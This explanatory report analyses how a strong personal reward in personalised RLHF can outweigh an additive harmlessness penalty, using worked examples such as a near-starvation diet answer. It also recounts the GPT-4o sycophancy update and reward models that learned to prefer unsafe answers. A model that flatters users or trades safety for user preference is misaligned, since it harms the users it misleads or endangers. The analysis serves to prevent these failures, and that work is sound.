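# How strong personal preferences can outweigh an additive harmlessness penalty, and how to prevent it

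## What is being added together: a personal reward and a shared harm penalty

Developers tune a personalised language model to a particular user's choices, so two people who type the same question can get answers that differ in length, tone or opinion. The tuning relies on a personal reward, a number that estimates how much the user would like a given response. Because some users will like harmful responses, developers can also score how harmful each response is, using the same measure for every user, and subtract a fixed multiple of that score from the personal reward. This subtraction is the additive penalty. It works while the two numbers stay in proportion, but the usual way of learning personal rewards doesn't ensure that they will.

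### Learning a reward from choices

The personal reward is a variant of a standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces as a replacement for hand-written reward functions. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore have a language model write two responses to each of many prompts and ask a person to pick one from each pair. They use these choices to train a reward model, typically a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number per response. Then they train the original model, now called the policy, to produce responses that get high numbers.

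What ties the picks to the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y1 and y2 are the two responses, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 3 for y1 and 2 for y2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks y1. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Rewards of 103 and 102 also give 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference. Training the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded picks as probable as possible under this formula. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this method.

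Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups them as direct alignment algorithms. They matter less here because an additive penalty must be subtracted from an explicit personal score.

### Making the reward personal

An ordinary reward model learns from the pooled choices of all users. If one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the model gives both answers about the same reward, and neither user gets what they want. A personal reward r_u(x, y) is a score for response y to prompt x, which developers can learn in several ways from the choices of one user u.

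The most literal way to build a personal reward is to train a separate reward model, or a separate set of add-on parameters, for each user. This can capture fine detail in a user's preferences. But one person supplies very few comparisons, and Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, warn that a model trained from scratch on so little data will overfit, reproducing the few choices it was trained on but predicting new ones badly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, point out that each update also requires another round of training, which takes a lot of computation when tastes shift often.

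Alternatively, all users can share one reward model that takes an extra input representing the user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), this input is a vector, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from a few of the user's comparisons, so a new user needs no training run. A cruder design puts the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. Wang's team tested how such models use these comparisons by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected", which reverses the user's preferences. Only 14% of the predictions that were correct before the swap changed. Including the comparisons greatly raised accuracy on the training data, so the models were using something in them, but apparently they relied little on which response the user had preferred.

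A third family describes each user by a set of weights on reward components that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = w_1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_K·φ_K(x, y)

Each φ_k scores the response on one aspect of style, and the weights w_k belong to the user. Suppose there are two components, conciseness and formality. One response scores 3 and −1 on them, another scores 1 and 2. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives the responses personal rewards of 2.2 and 1.2, a difference of 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts the chance of picking the first at 73%. A user with the weights the other way round gets −0.2 and 1.8, and picks the second with a probability of 88%. (Real components come out of training and carry no such tidy names.)

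*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system of this kind, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF). An encoder summarises a small set of the user's comparisons as a probability distribution, which is wide when the comparisons are few or conflict. Each shared component also has a distribution in the same space, and it gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a VRF personal reward is a weighted average of the component scores. The formula in Cai's paper is otherwise the same but does not restrict the weights this way. For a new user, VRF computes the weights in under a millisecond once the language model has processed the comparisons.

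Lee and colleagues report that VRF predicts 95.3% of held-out choices on a benchmark of simulated users with very diverse tastes, compared with 90.4% for a single pooled reward model. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots, the figures are 61.8% and 60.1%. PRISM users have only 5.7 conversations each on average, so there is little data to learn from. The personal reward is therefore a rough estimate that is wrong about nearly four in ten of these users' choices, but the sum below uses it as if it were a measurement.

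### The harm score and the sum

Nothing prevents the personal reward from favoring harmful responses. If a user reliably picks them, a good personal reward model will score them highly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not explicitly enforce safety constraints and suggest, as one remedy, combining the personal reward with a safety model that all users share.

The best-known method for training such a model comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For example, if a model is asked how to become a serial killer, a thorough, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and separate questions let annotators record both facts. The crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, with "safe" reserved for responses that pose no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and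 colleagues used the harmlessness judgements and safety labels to train a "cost model", which outputs a harm score c(x, y) that is above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones.

The harm score is an estimate too. In the version that Dai's team trained on data from all their rounds, the sign of the score correctly classified 86% of test responses as harmful or harmless, but the scores matched human judgments of which of two responses was more harmful only 70% of the time. The score is thus better at detecting harm than at measuring its degree, and the additive penalty uses the size of the score as well as its sign. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the related objection that training on pairs forces the model to give one response a higher harm score even when both are benign.

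With both numbers in hand, the builder trains the policy π for user u to maximise

E[ r_u(x, y) − λ·c(x, y) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y to them. The penalty weight λ is a fixed positive number that sets how much personal reward one unit of harm cancels. The reference policy π_ref is the model before personal training. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and is zero if they have not moved. The KL strength β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the KL term, training could push the policy toward whatever odd text scores highest, including text on which both scoring models are unreliable.

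This problem has an exact solution. Calandriello and colleagues give it for a single reward, and putting r_u − λc in the place of that reward yields

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r_u(x, y) − λ·c(x, y)) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each response's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of its combined score, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. If the policy chooses only between two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose combined scores differ by 2, it gives the better-scoring one 88% of the time with β = 1, 98% with β = 0.5, and 62% with β = 4. A smaller β lets both the personal reward and the penalty change behaviour more. This solution is the target of training, though actual training only approximates it.

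This form is convenient for builders. It has one number to tune, and the combined score is an ordinary reward, so it works with any method that can maximise a reward. That includes simply sampling several responses and keeping the top scorer, which Lee and colleagues do to test VRF. The harm model is expensive to build but needs building only once. *Safe RLHF* came with publicly released models, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm score from one of them almost three years later. The saving is even greater in a personalised system, where a million users can share one harm model and one λ.

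The penalty weight still needs tuning. Dai and colleagues tried the fixed-weight form on a 7-billion-parameter model with a single reward for everybody, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. At weights of 0.5 and below, and 5 and above, training favored one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of their own method, which adjusts the weight during training.

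### A price on harm, or a rule against it

An additive penalty is a soft penalty, meaning that enough personal reward can offset a response's harm. At λ = 2, a response that is one unit more harmful than its rival needs two more units of personal reward to match the rival's total score, and with three more it scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-unit difference in reward means that a user picks the preferred response 88% of the time, which is a clear preference but not an extreme one.

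This report uses "priority of safety" to mean a strict rule that no personal reward, however large, makes a clearly harmful response score above an available safe one. A safe response is nearly always available, since the policy can refuse. The restriction to clearly harmful responses matters more because, with a harm model that misclassifies one response in seven, a rule triggered by the slightest positive harm score would block many harmless answers.

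Some harms can sensibly be traded off against personal preference. If a user enjoys blunt or sarcastic replies and the harm model scores those replies slightly above zero, it seems reasonable that a strong preference should win. Hardly anyone would extend this to instructions for hurting people, where the strength of the user's wish is no reason to grant it and may well be a reason to refuse. The additive form distinguishes these cases only by their harm scores and trades both off against preference at the same rate.

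Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a strict rule that every response to every prompt must stay within a harm limit. They judge this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average harm score instead and turn that limit into a penalty term. A limit on the average is much weaker than a limit on each response, because harmless responses score below zero and can offset a few harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that there is no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

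Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, address the same problem by examining how large the penalty must be. They study users who want different things but share a dislike of unsafe behaviour, and they write each user's reward as a personal part plus a shared part, which is −K for anything unsafe and zero otherwise. Ideally, they say, K would be infinite, but they prove that a finite K is enough for every user to rank every safe course of action above every unsafe one, provided that K is large compared with the personal part. For a single response, K must exceed twice the largest personal reward, in absolute value, that any user can give. A finite penalty can therefore work as a prohibition, but only if the personal reward has a limit and the builder knows what it is. The Bradley-Terry formula does not supply that limit, because it accepts rewards of any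 size.

It also does not ensure that a unit of reward means the same thing for different users. Poddar and colleagues warn that rewards learned from comparisons can have vastly different scales from one user to the next. In the experiment with seven weights, which used one reward model and hence one unit, all the weights that worked tolerably were between 0.5 and 5. If a user's rewards are ten times larger, subtracting λc from them ranks responses exactly as a weight of λ/10 would have on the old scale. For any λ in that range, this equivalent weight is no higher than 0.5, the bottom of the range. A single λ, fixed in units of personal reward, can therefore penalize harm more heavily for some users than for others, relative to their preferences.

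## Calculating when the penalty loses

A builder who can estimate a few numbers can calculate, before training, whether the penalty will hold for a given user and prompt. The calculation compares a harmful response with a safe response to the same prompt. The preference gap is the harmful response's personal reward minus the safe response's. The harm gap is the harmful response's harm score minus the safe response's.

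### The break-even condition

Writing out r_u − λc for both responses and collecting the harm scores on one side shows that the harmful response has the higher combined score when

preference gap > λ · harm gap

With λ = 5 and a harm gap of 1, the penalty loses once the preference gap exceeds 5. At exactly 5 the two responses tie, no matter how dangerous the harmful one is. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, criticise weighted sums because an unacceptably harmful response can get the same total as one that is safe and adequately helpful.

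Such ties don't require extreme preferences. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that works for any two properties, applied here to helpfulness and harmlessness. Judges compare each of two responses with reference answers that are good enough on each property. One response wins 90% of the time on both. The other wins 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% of the time on harmlessness, so judges usually find it more harmful than the reference answer. If both rewards come from the Bradley-Terry model and the builder adds them, the two responses get exactly the same total.

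A higher score does not by itself make a response likely, because the trained policy also depends on how likely each response was beforehand. The previous section gave the exact solution of the training problem. Dividing that expression for the harmful response by the same expression for the safe one, and taking natural logarithms, gives

log(odds of harmful to safe) = log(reference odds) + (preference gap − λ · harm gap) / β

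The reference odds are the probability of the harmful response divided by that of the safe one under the reference policy. At β = 1, each extra unit of preference gap multiplies the trained policy's odds by about 2.7, however large the gap already is. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that people prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, though hardly anyone would notice the difference in quality.

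Two break-even points follow from the formula. If the preference gap is above λ · harm gap, training makes the harmful response more likely, relative to the safe one, than it was under the reference policy. For the harmful response to become more likely than the safe one outright, the gap must also make up for the reference odds:

preference gap > λ · harm gap − β · log(reference odds)

A reference policy that already avoids harm gives the harmful response odds well below one, so the logarithm of those odds is negative and the outright break-even point is higher. The extra margin comes from the reference policy's earlier training and the KL term.

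A real model can give many harmful answers and many safe ones, with different scores. The same formula works for the two groups if the builder replaces each group's single score with β · log(average of exp(score/β)), where the average weights the group's responses by their probability under the reference policy. This value is never below the group's ordinary average score, and at small β it is close to the group's best score. A few harmful answers that suit the user very well can therefore matter more than the typical harmful answer.

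### Two users with the same taste

This example uses illustrative numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Let λ = 5, β = 1, the harm gap be 1 and the reference odds be 1 to 99, so the reference policy gives the harmful response 1% of the time. Users A and B rank all responses identically, but B's rewards are 12 times A's (the next section explains why). Both prefer the harmful response on this prompt, A with a preference gap of 1 and B with a gap of 12.

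For A, the log-odds are −4.6 + (1 − 5) = −8.6, a probability of about one in 5,400. Training has made the model much safer for A than the reference policy was. For B, the log-odds are −4.6 + (12 − 5) = 2.4, a probability of about 0.92. The probability reaches 0.5 when the gap is 5 + 4.6, or about 9.6.

| Preference gap | Chance that the user picks the harmful response (Bradley-Terry) | Probability that the trained policy gives it |
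|---|---|---|
| 1 (user A) | 73% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 9.6 | 99.99% | 50% |
| 12 (user B) | 99.999% | 92% |

Between gaps of 5 and 12, the user's predicted choices barely change, while the policy goes from almost always safe to almost always harmful.

The penalty divides the odds of the harmful response by e^5, about 148, for both users. Without it, the probability would be 2.7% for A and 99.94% for B. The penalty fails for B because B's preference multiplies the odds by about 163,000.

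A larger β would help B. At β = 4, the outright break-even gap rises to about 23 and B's probability of a harmful response falls to 5.5%. But A's probability rises from 0.02% to 0.37%, because a strong KL term also limits how much safer than the reference the policy can become. The larger β also weakens harmless personalisation, since a preference gap of 1 between two equally safe responses now multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the break-even gap to 7.3 and makes the harmful response nearly certain for B.

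### User B never asked for harm

An ordinary history of preferences can lead to the same numbers, even if B doesn't want dangerous content. Suppose B always picks the more direct of two answers and dislikes caveats. This does no damage on questions about cooking or spreadsheets. Then B asks how to lose a lot of weight in the three weeks before a wedding. The safe answer suggests a modest target and recommends seeing a doctor about anything faster. The harmful answer sets out a near-starvation diet, day by day, with no warnings.

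Suppose that the personal reward is a weighted sum of two components, directness and absence of caveats, and that the harmful answer scores 1.2 higher on directness and 0.8 higher on absence of caveats. Users A and B have the same tastes, but B's are stronger. A has a weight of 0.5 on each component, which gives a preference gap of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. B has a weight of 6 on each, which gives a gap of 7.2 + 4.8 = 12. Neither component measures harm, but the gap is large because the safe answer to this prompt is safe only with its caveats.

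People's choices in existing datasets show both a preference for direct answers and a dislike of harm. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a network to describe the differences between paired responses as a small set of readable features, then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences between assistant replies, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised the win rate by 7 points, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14. Engaging with violent or illegal requests also lowered it by 14 points.

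On LMArena, by contrast, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, the refusals were correct and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes, and it picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the votes in 1,000 of the most affected comparisons raised its accuracy to 46.2%.

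These are averages over groups, and the features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Finding out how many individual users resemble B would require the user-by-user tests described later. Still, the averages suggest that B's tastes are common, and the LMArena result shows that a reward model trained on ordinary votes can learn to prefer unsafe answers. B is unusual in the example because of the size of the rewards.

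### The weight that would be enough

A builder can also run the calculation backwards, choosing the highest acceptable probability of the harmful response, ε, and solving for λ:

λ ≥ [preference gap + β · (log(reference odds) + log((1 − ε)/ε))] / harm gap

For ε = 0.001, log((1 − ε)/ε) is 6.9. User A needs a weight of at least 1 − 4.6 + 6.9 = 3.3, and user B needs at least 12 − 4.6 + 6.9 = 14.3. With a harm gap of 1, the required weight rises by the same amount as the preference gap. A weight of 5 meets the one-in-a-thousand limit only up to a preference gap of 2.7. A user with that gap would pick the harmful response about 94% of the time.

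The harm gap matters as much as the preference gap. If the harm model scores the harmful response only half a unit above the safe one, instead of one unit, both required weights double, to 6.6 for A and 28.6 for B. Errors in the size of the harm gap therefore directly change the required weight. If all users share one λ, it must be large enough for the user and prompt that require the most, so other users get a heavier penalty than they need. A later section discusses the drawbacks for them.

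The bound Lin and Brown proved for a single response follows the same logic but uses the largest possible preference gap, which is twice the largest personal reward. Their full condition multiplies this bound by the number of steps in a course of action, because a single unsafe step incurs the penalty once while personal reward builds up at every step. If a chatbot earns personal reward on each turn of a ten-turn conversation and gives one harmful reply, their guarantee requires a penalty ten times as large as for a single response. Their condition applies to scores, so it doesn't use the reference odds or β.

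In practice, builders usually find the weight by trial and error. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a therapy chatbot on counselling-skill scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, minus a weighted safety penalty. The project tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and adopted 0.1. Removing the penalty raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43, while weights of 0.2 and 1 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training. The weight of 0.1 is right only for scores on that scale. If the skill scores ran from 0 to 10, it would have the same effect as a weight of 0.01 does on the original scale.

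The formula describes the policy that training aims for, but training can fall short of it. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, warns that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of their weights. Dropping the caveats is probably easier to learn than judging which requests are dangerous, so a builder should treat the calculated weight as a starting point and measure what the trained model does.

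### Choosing the best of several samples

The sum behaves differently in best-of-n sampling, which skips training and returns the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each response under this method. The probability depends on the scores only through their order, and it includes no β or KL term for the preference gap to overcome. The break-even gap is therefore λ · harm gap, which is 5 in the example instead of 9.6.

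Taking more samples makes the system more dangerous for B and safer for A. For B, the harmful response scores higher, so the system returns it if it appears even once among the samples. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 15% for 16 samples, 47% for 64 and 92% for 250. For A, the safe response scores higher, so the system returns a harmful one only if every sample is harmful. With two samples, the probability of that is one in 10,000.

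The two methods also fail for different users. Someone with a preference gap of 6 gets the harmful response 2.7% of the time from the trained policy, but 47% of the time from the best of 64 samples, the same rate as B. A weight that looks adequate in a trained model may therefore be too low when the builder uses the same scores to choose among samples.

The number of samples limits the damage in best-of-n sampling, since the system can't return a response that the reference policy never produces. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, about 3.2 for 64 samples. This limit holds for any reward, including one that favors harm, so a small KL divergence is not evidence that the penalty is working.

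### Scaling the whole objective and scaling one part

Users A and B agree about everything, but B's rewards are 12 times A's. Whether that factor of 12 matters depends on what it multiplies.

If a builder multiplies the entire objective by 12, including the KL term, the best policy stays the same. If the builder multiplies only the combined score, r_u − λc, the effect is the same as dividing β by 12. The policy moves further from the reference, but the order of the responses doesn't change and no harmful response overtakes a safe one. For user A, the log-odds of the harmful response would go from −8.6 to −4.6 + 12 · (1 − 5) = −52.6, making it rarer still. (A smaller β is not always good, of course. Where a harmful response already has the higher score, it becomes more likely.)

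Multiplying the personal reward alone is different:

12·r_A − 5·c = 12 · (r_A − 0.42·c)

B gets the same policy that A would get if the builder cut the penalty weight λ from 5 to 0.42 and the KL strength β from 1 to 0.083. To give B the same policy as A without changing the rewards, the builder would have to raise both λ and β twelvefold, to 60 and 12. A penalty weight of 60 is far more than the 14.3 calculated earlier, because 14.3 only keeps one harmful response rare and doesn't restore A's whole balance between preference, harm and closeness to the reference.

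Some training methods rescale rewards automatically, but this doesn't always correct an imbalance between them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, adds up the rewards of each response, then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. This rescales the whole sum, so the rewards keep the same sizes relative to each other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that rescaling one of the rewards can change which responses GRPO favors.

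They also show how much each reward affects the training signal. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, a reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose harm scores and A's personal rewards both have a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 5, so the penalty term has a standard deviation of 5. For A, the penalty's correlation with the training signal is 0.98 in absolute value. For B, whose personal rewards have a standard deviation of 12, it falls to 5/13, or 0.38, and the personal reward's correlation is 0.92.

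Ichihara and colleagues saw this imbalance when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability, whose scores varied more. For one of the three models, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model ended up answering in simple English with no Japanese characters. Accuracy also fell for the other two models, though a separate judge model still rated their translations better than those from before training.

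The effect can also be milder. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained models to call software tools, with a graded reward for correct calls and a yes-or-no reward for following the required format. Because the graded reward was larger, the format didn't improve under GRPO until step 25. The finished models still scored about as well on a tool-calling benchmark as those trained with other methods. In that task, though, a response can be both correct and properly formatted. For user B's diet question, the personal reward and the penalty favor opposite answers, and more training won't resolve that conflict.

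A deployed system has had a related problem that affected its users as a whole rather than one person. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and the model did well in offline evaluations and small user trials. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

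The usual accuracy test for a personal reward model would not reveal the difference between A and B either. It counts how often the model gives the higher reward to the response the user picked, and multiplying every reward by 12 does not change that count.

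## Where extreme personal rewards come from

In the example, user B's rewards are 12 times user A's, although the two users rank every response identically. A Bradley-Terry reward model estimates the gap in reward between two responses from how consistently the user chooses one over the other. People can be very consistent about trivial things, and recorded choices contain no direct evidence of how much anyone cares, so B's larger rewards don't show that B cares 12 times as much.

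### What pairwise choices settle

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so preference data can't determine whether every response to a prompt should score 100 points higher. A learned reward can therefore contain a different arbitrary shift for each prompt. These shifts don't affect the trained policy, which also depends only on differences. They do matter if a builder compares raw scores across prompts, for example by applying one cut-off to all of them.

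A change of scale does alter the predictions. Suppose a user sees 100 similar pairs and picks the more direct answer in 73 of them. A gap of 1 predicts this result. A gap of 12 would make each of the 27 contrary choices a 1-in-160,000 event, so it fits the record very badly. If p is the share of choices that go to the preferred response, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds:

gap = logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

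| Share of choices for the preferred response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | infinite |

Going from 90% to 99% changes nine choices in a hundred and adds 2.4 to the reward gap, while going from 99% to 99.9% changes only about one and adds almost as much.

### When every choice agrees

If a user always picks the same response, no finite preference gap fits best, because a larger gap always predicts the user's choices slightly better. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that with an infinite gap, the exact solution gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the KL strength. An additive penalty also fails, because no fixed multiple of a finite harm gap can offset an infinite preference gap.

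Azar and colleagues point out that, with only a few observations, a user who truly prefers one option 80% of the time can easily look like one who always prefers it. A user with the 80% preference chooses that option in three comparisons out of three about half the time, and in ten out of ten about 11% of the time. Personal reward models often have to work with records this short.

Personalisation also removes the disagreement between people that keeps pooled rewards moderate. Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other, so disagreement pulls it away from 0 and 1. With a single user, only that user's own inconsistency does this. If half of all users always want bullet points and the other half never do, the pooled reward gap between responses with and without bullet points is zero, while the best-fitting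 gap for each user is infinite.

Trained reward models output finite rewards. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice these models underfit unanimous data, and argue that this makes RLHF more robust than methods that train the policy directly on preferences. But the size of the reward gap then depends on the training set-up as well as the user. In the simplest case, where gradient descent adjusts a single gap to fit unanimous choices, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. Two users with the same record could get different reward scales just because the builder trained one model for longer.

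### Regularisation slows the growth

Builders can discourage large gaps by regularising the reward model, that is, by adding a cost for large values to its training loss. One version assumes in advance that a gap g follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. After n identical choices, the most probable gap is the solution of

g · (1 + e^g) = 10n

One choice gives a gap of about 1.6, 10 choices give 3.4, 100 give 5.2 and 1,000 give 7.2. The gap grows slowly but without limit. At 100 choices it exceeds 5, the point at which personal preference began to outweigh the penalty in the earlier example.

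The gap grows with the number of choices as well as their consistency. Someone with 100 recorded choices gets a larger gap than someone with 10, even if both always choose the same way, so the harm penalty would be weakest for the most active users. Reducing the variance from 10 to 1 has the same effect as dividing the number of choices by ten. This delays the problem, but it also flattens the rewards of users who have given little feedback.

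*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. To prevent this, it adds a KL term to the reward model's loss, separate from the KL term that restrains the policy. According to the paper's analysis, the best-fitting probability then stays below 1 and the reward gap grows less at the extreme. The gap is therefore finite, but it can still exceed λ times the harm gap.

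How a personal reward combines its components can also limit its scale. In VRF, Lee and colleagues' system, a user's weights sum to one, so the user's gap can't exceed the largest gap on any single component. Consistent users still tend to get larger gaps than users with mixed tastes. If two components give gaps of 4 and −2, a user with all the weight on the first gets a gap of 4, while a user who splits the weight equally gets 1. VRF's training loss also moderates the predicted probability when the components disagree about a pair. A user with all the weight on one component has no such disagreement, so the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

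Cai and colleagues fit the user's weights by gradient descent and state no limit on their size. In their experiments, each user's weights stay close to a shared initial value because they take only one small step from it. A builder who instead kept training until the weights fitted a unanimous record as well as possible would lose this protection against extreme weights.

### Consistent or intense?

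The Bradley-Terry model sets reward gaps by how consistently a user chooses, so it can assign a larger gap to a preference the user cares less about. A user who slightly prefers British spelling may pick it every time when the two answers are otherwise the same. The same user may care far more about how a chatbot talks about a bereavement, but choose less predictably there because each answer gets something right.

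We can derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that the user adds a suitable type of random noise to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. Doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every probability the same, so a user's choices determine only the size of the reward gap relative to the noise. The model fixes the noise at the same size for everyone, so differences in how consistently users choose become differences in their rewards. B's rewards could therefore be 12 times A's because B has stronger tastes, or because B applies the same tastes more consistently.

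Poddar and colleagues warn about unequal scales because, in experiments with their method, Variational Preference Learning, different user vectors produced rewards of "vastly different scales". They say this makes it harder to train one policy for many users and prevents a direct comparison of scores to find where users disagree.

Poddar and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of information about scale in pairwise choices. They illustrate it with two reward functions, one scoring a pair of options 100 and 50 and the other scoring them 50 and 0, which fit a choice equally well. But the gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows a shift. Rewards of 100 and 50 compared with 10 and 5 would be a change of scale, with gaps of 50 and 5. These do give different predictions, but only just: the smaller gap already puts the chance of the preferred option at 99.3%. The team's concern is therefore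 justified for large gaps, where the data barely distinguish one scale from another. (Their remedy, which replaces raw rewards with probabilities, comes up in a later section.)

Cai and colleagues warn of an ethical risk that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may "amplify preference extremes", but they do not measure this effect. Still, the logit formula predicts amplification when a user's feedback record is short and happens to be unanimous.

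### Asking users how strongly they feel

If choices don't show intensity, a builder can ask about it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators say whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, coded as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They then compared two ways of using the answer when training a reward model:

margin loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

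scaled loss = −m · log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

The margin loss, which comes from earlier work, pushes the preference gap above the margin m. Suppose a user picks one response 90% of the time and rates every preference as equally strong. The ordinary loss fits a gap of 2.2. The margin loss fits a gap of 3.1 if the user always answers "slightly better" and 5.1 if the user always answers "much better". Strength ratings therefore directly affect the gap, and a habit of answering "much better" can be enough to raise it past a break-even point of 5.

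The scaled loss treats a "much better" choice like three ordinary ones. For the same user, the fitted gap stays at 2.2 because the multiplier applies equally to choices in both directions. The multiplier changes the fitted gap when strengths differ. If a user once finds the first response much better and once finds the second slightly better, the ordinary loss fits a gap of 0 and the scaled loss fits 1.1. Under regularisation with the Gaussian assumption used above, a single "much better" choice also raises the gap from 1.6 to 2.4. Neither loss limits the gap when all the choices agree.

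Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch with each loss and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. The scaled loss scored 92.7%, against 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the margin loss. This result supports collecting strength ratings to rank responses well, but it doesn't show that any of the losses puts users on a common scale.

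Ratings are also noisy. The annotators' raw answers agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.489, where 1 is perfect. The team averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner, which raised kappa to 0.878. A builder learning one person's reward can't average that person's ratings with anyone else's, so personal habits in using the rating scale stay in the data.

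Some margins come from a model rather than from people. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a method for training role-playing chatbots, computes the margin from the reward model's own text probabilities. The margin is large when the model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. This may help a model learn to rank responses, but it reflects the model's confidence and doesn't measure how strongly a user feels.

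### Responses the user never judged

Even with a strict prior, the reward gap between one pair of responses would reach user B's 12 only after an implausible number of identical choices, almost 200,000 under the Gaussian assumption above. Gaps that large arise much more easily through extrapolation, when the reward model scores responses that differ more than any pair the user has judged.

Suppose that in A's and B's everyday comparisons, one answer typically scores 0.3 higher than the other on both directness and absence of caveats. A's weights of 0.5 give a gap of 0.3, so A picks the more direct answer 57% of the time. B's weights of 6 give a gap of 3.6, so B picks it 97% of the time. Under the same Gaussian assumption, about 14 unanimous choices would produce a gap of 3.6. On the diet question, where the answers differ by 1.2 and 0.8, the same weights give the earlier gaps of 1 for A and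 12 for B.

The 99.999% preference for a near-starvation diet comes from assuming that each additional unit of directness is worth as much to B as the first. None of B's choices support it. B might find the diet alarming, but training data about cooking and spreadsheets wouldn't show that. B's everyday choices also don't determine how much weight belongs to directness and how much to absence of caveats. Weights of 12 on directness and 0 on absence of caveats would fit those choices as well as the reverse, but the gap on the diet question would be 14.4 in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

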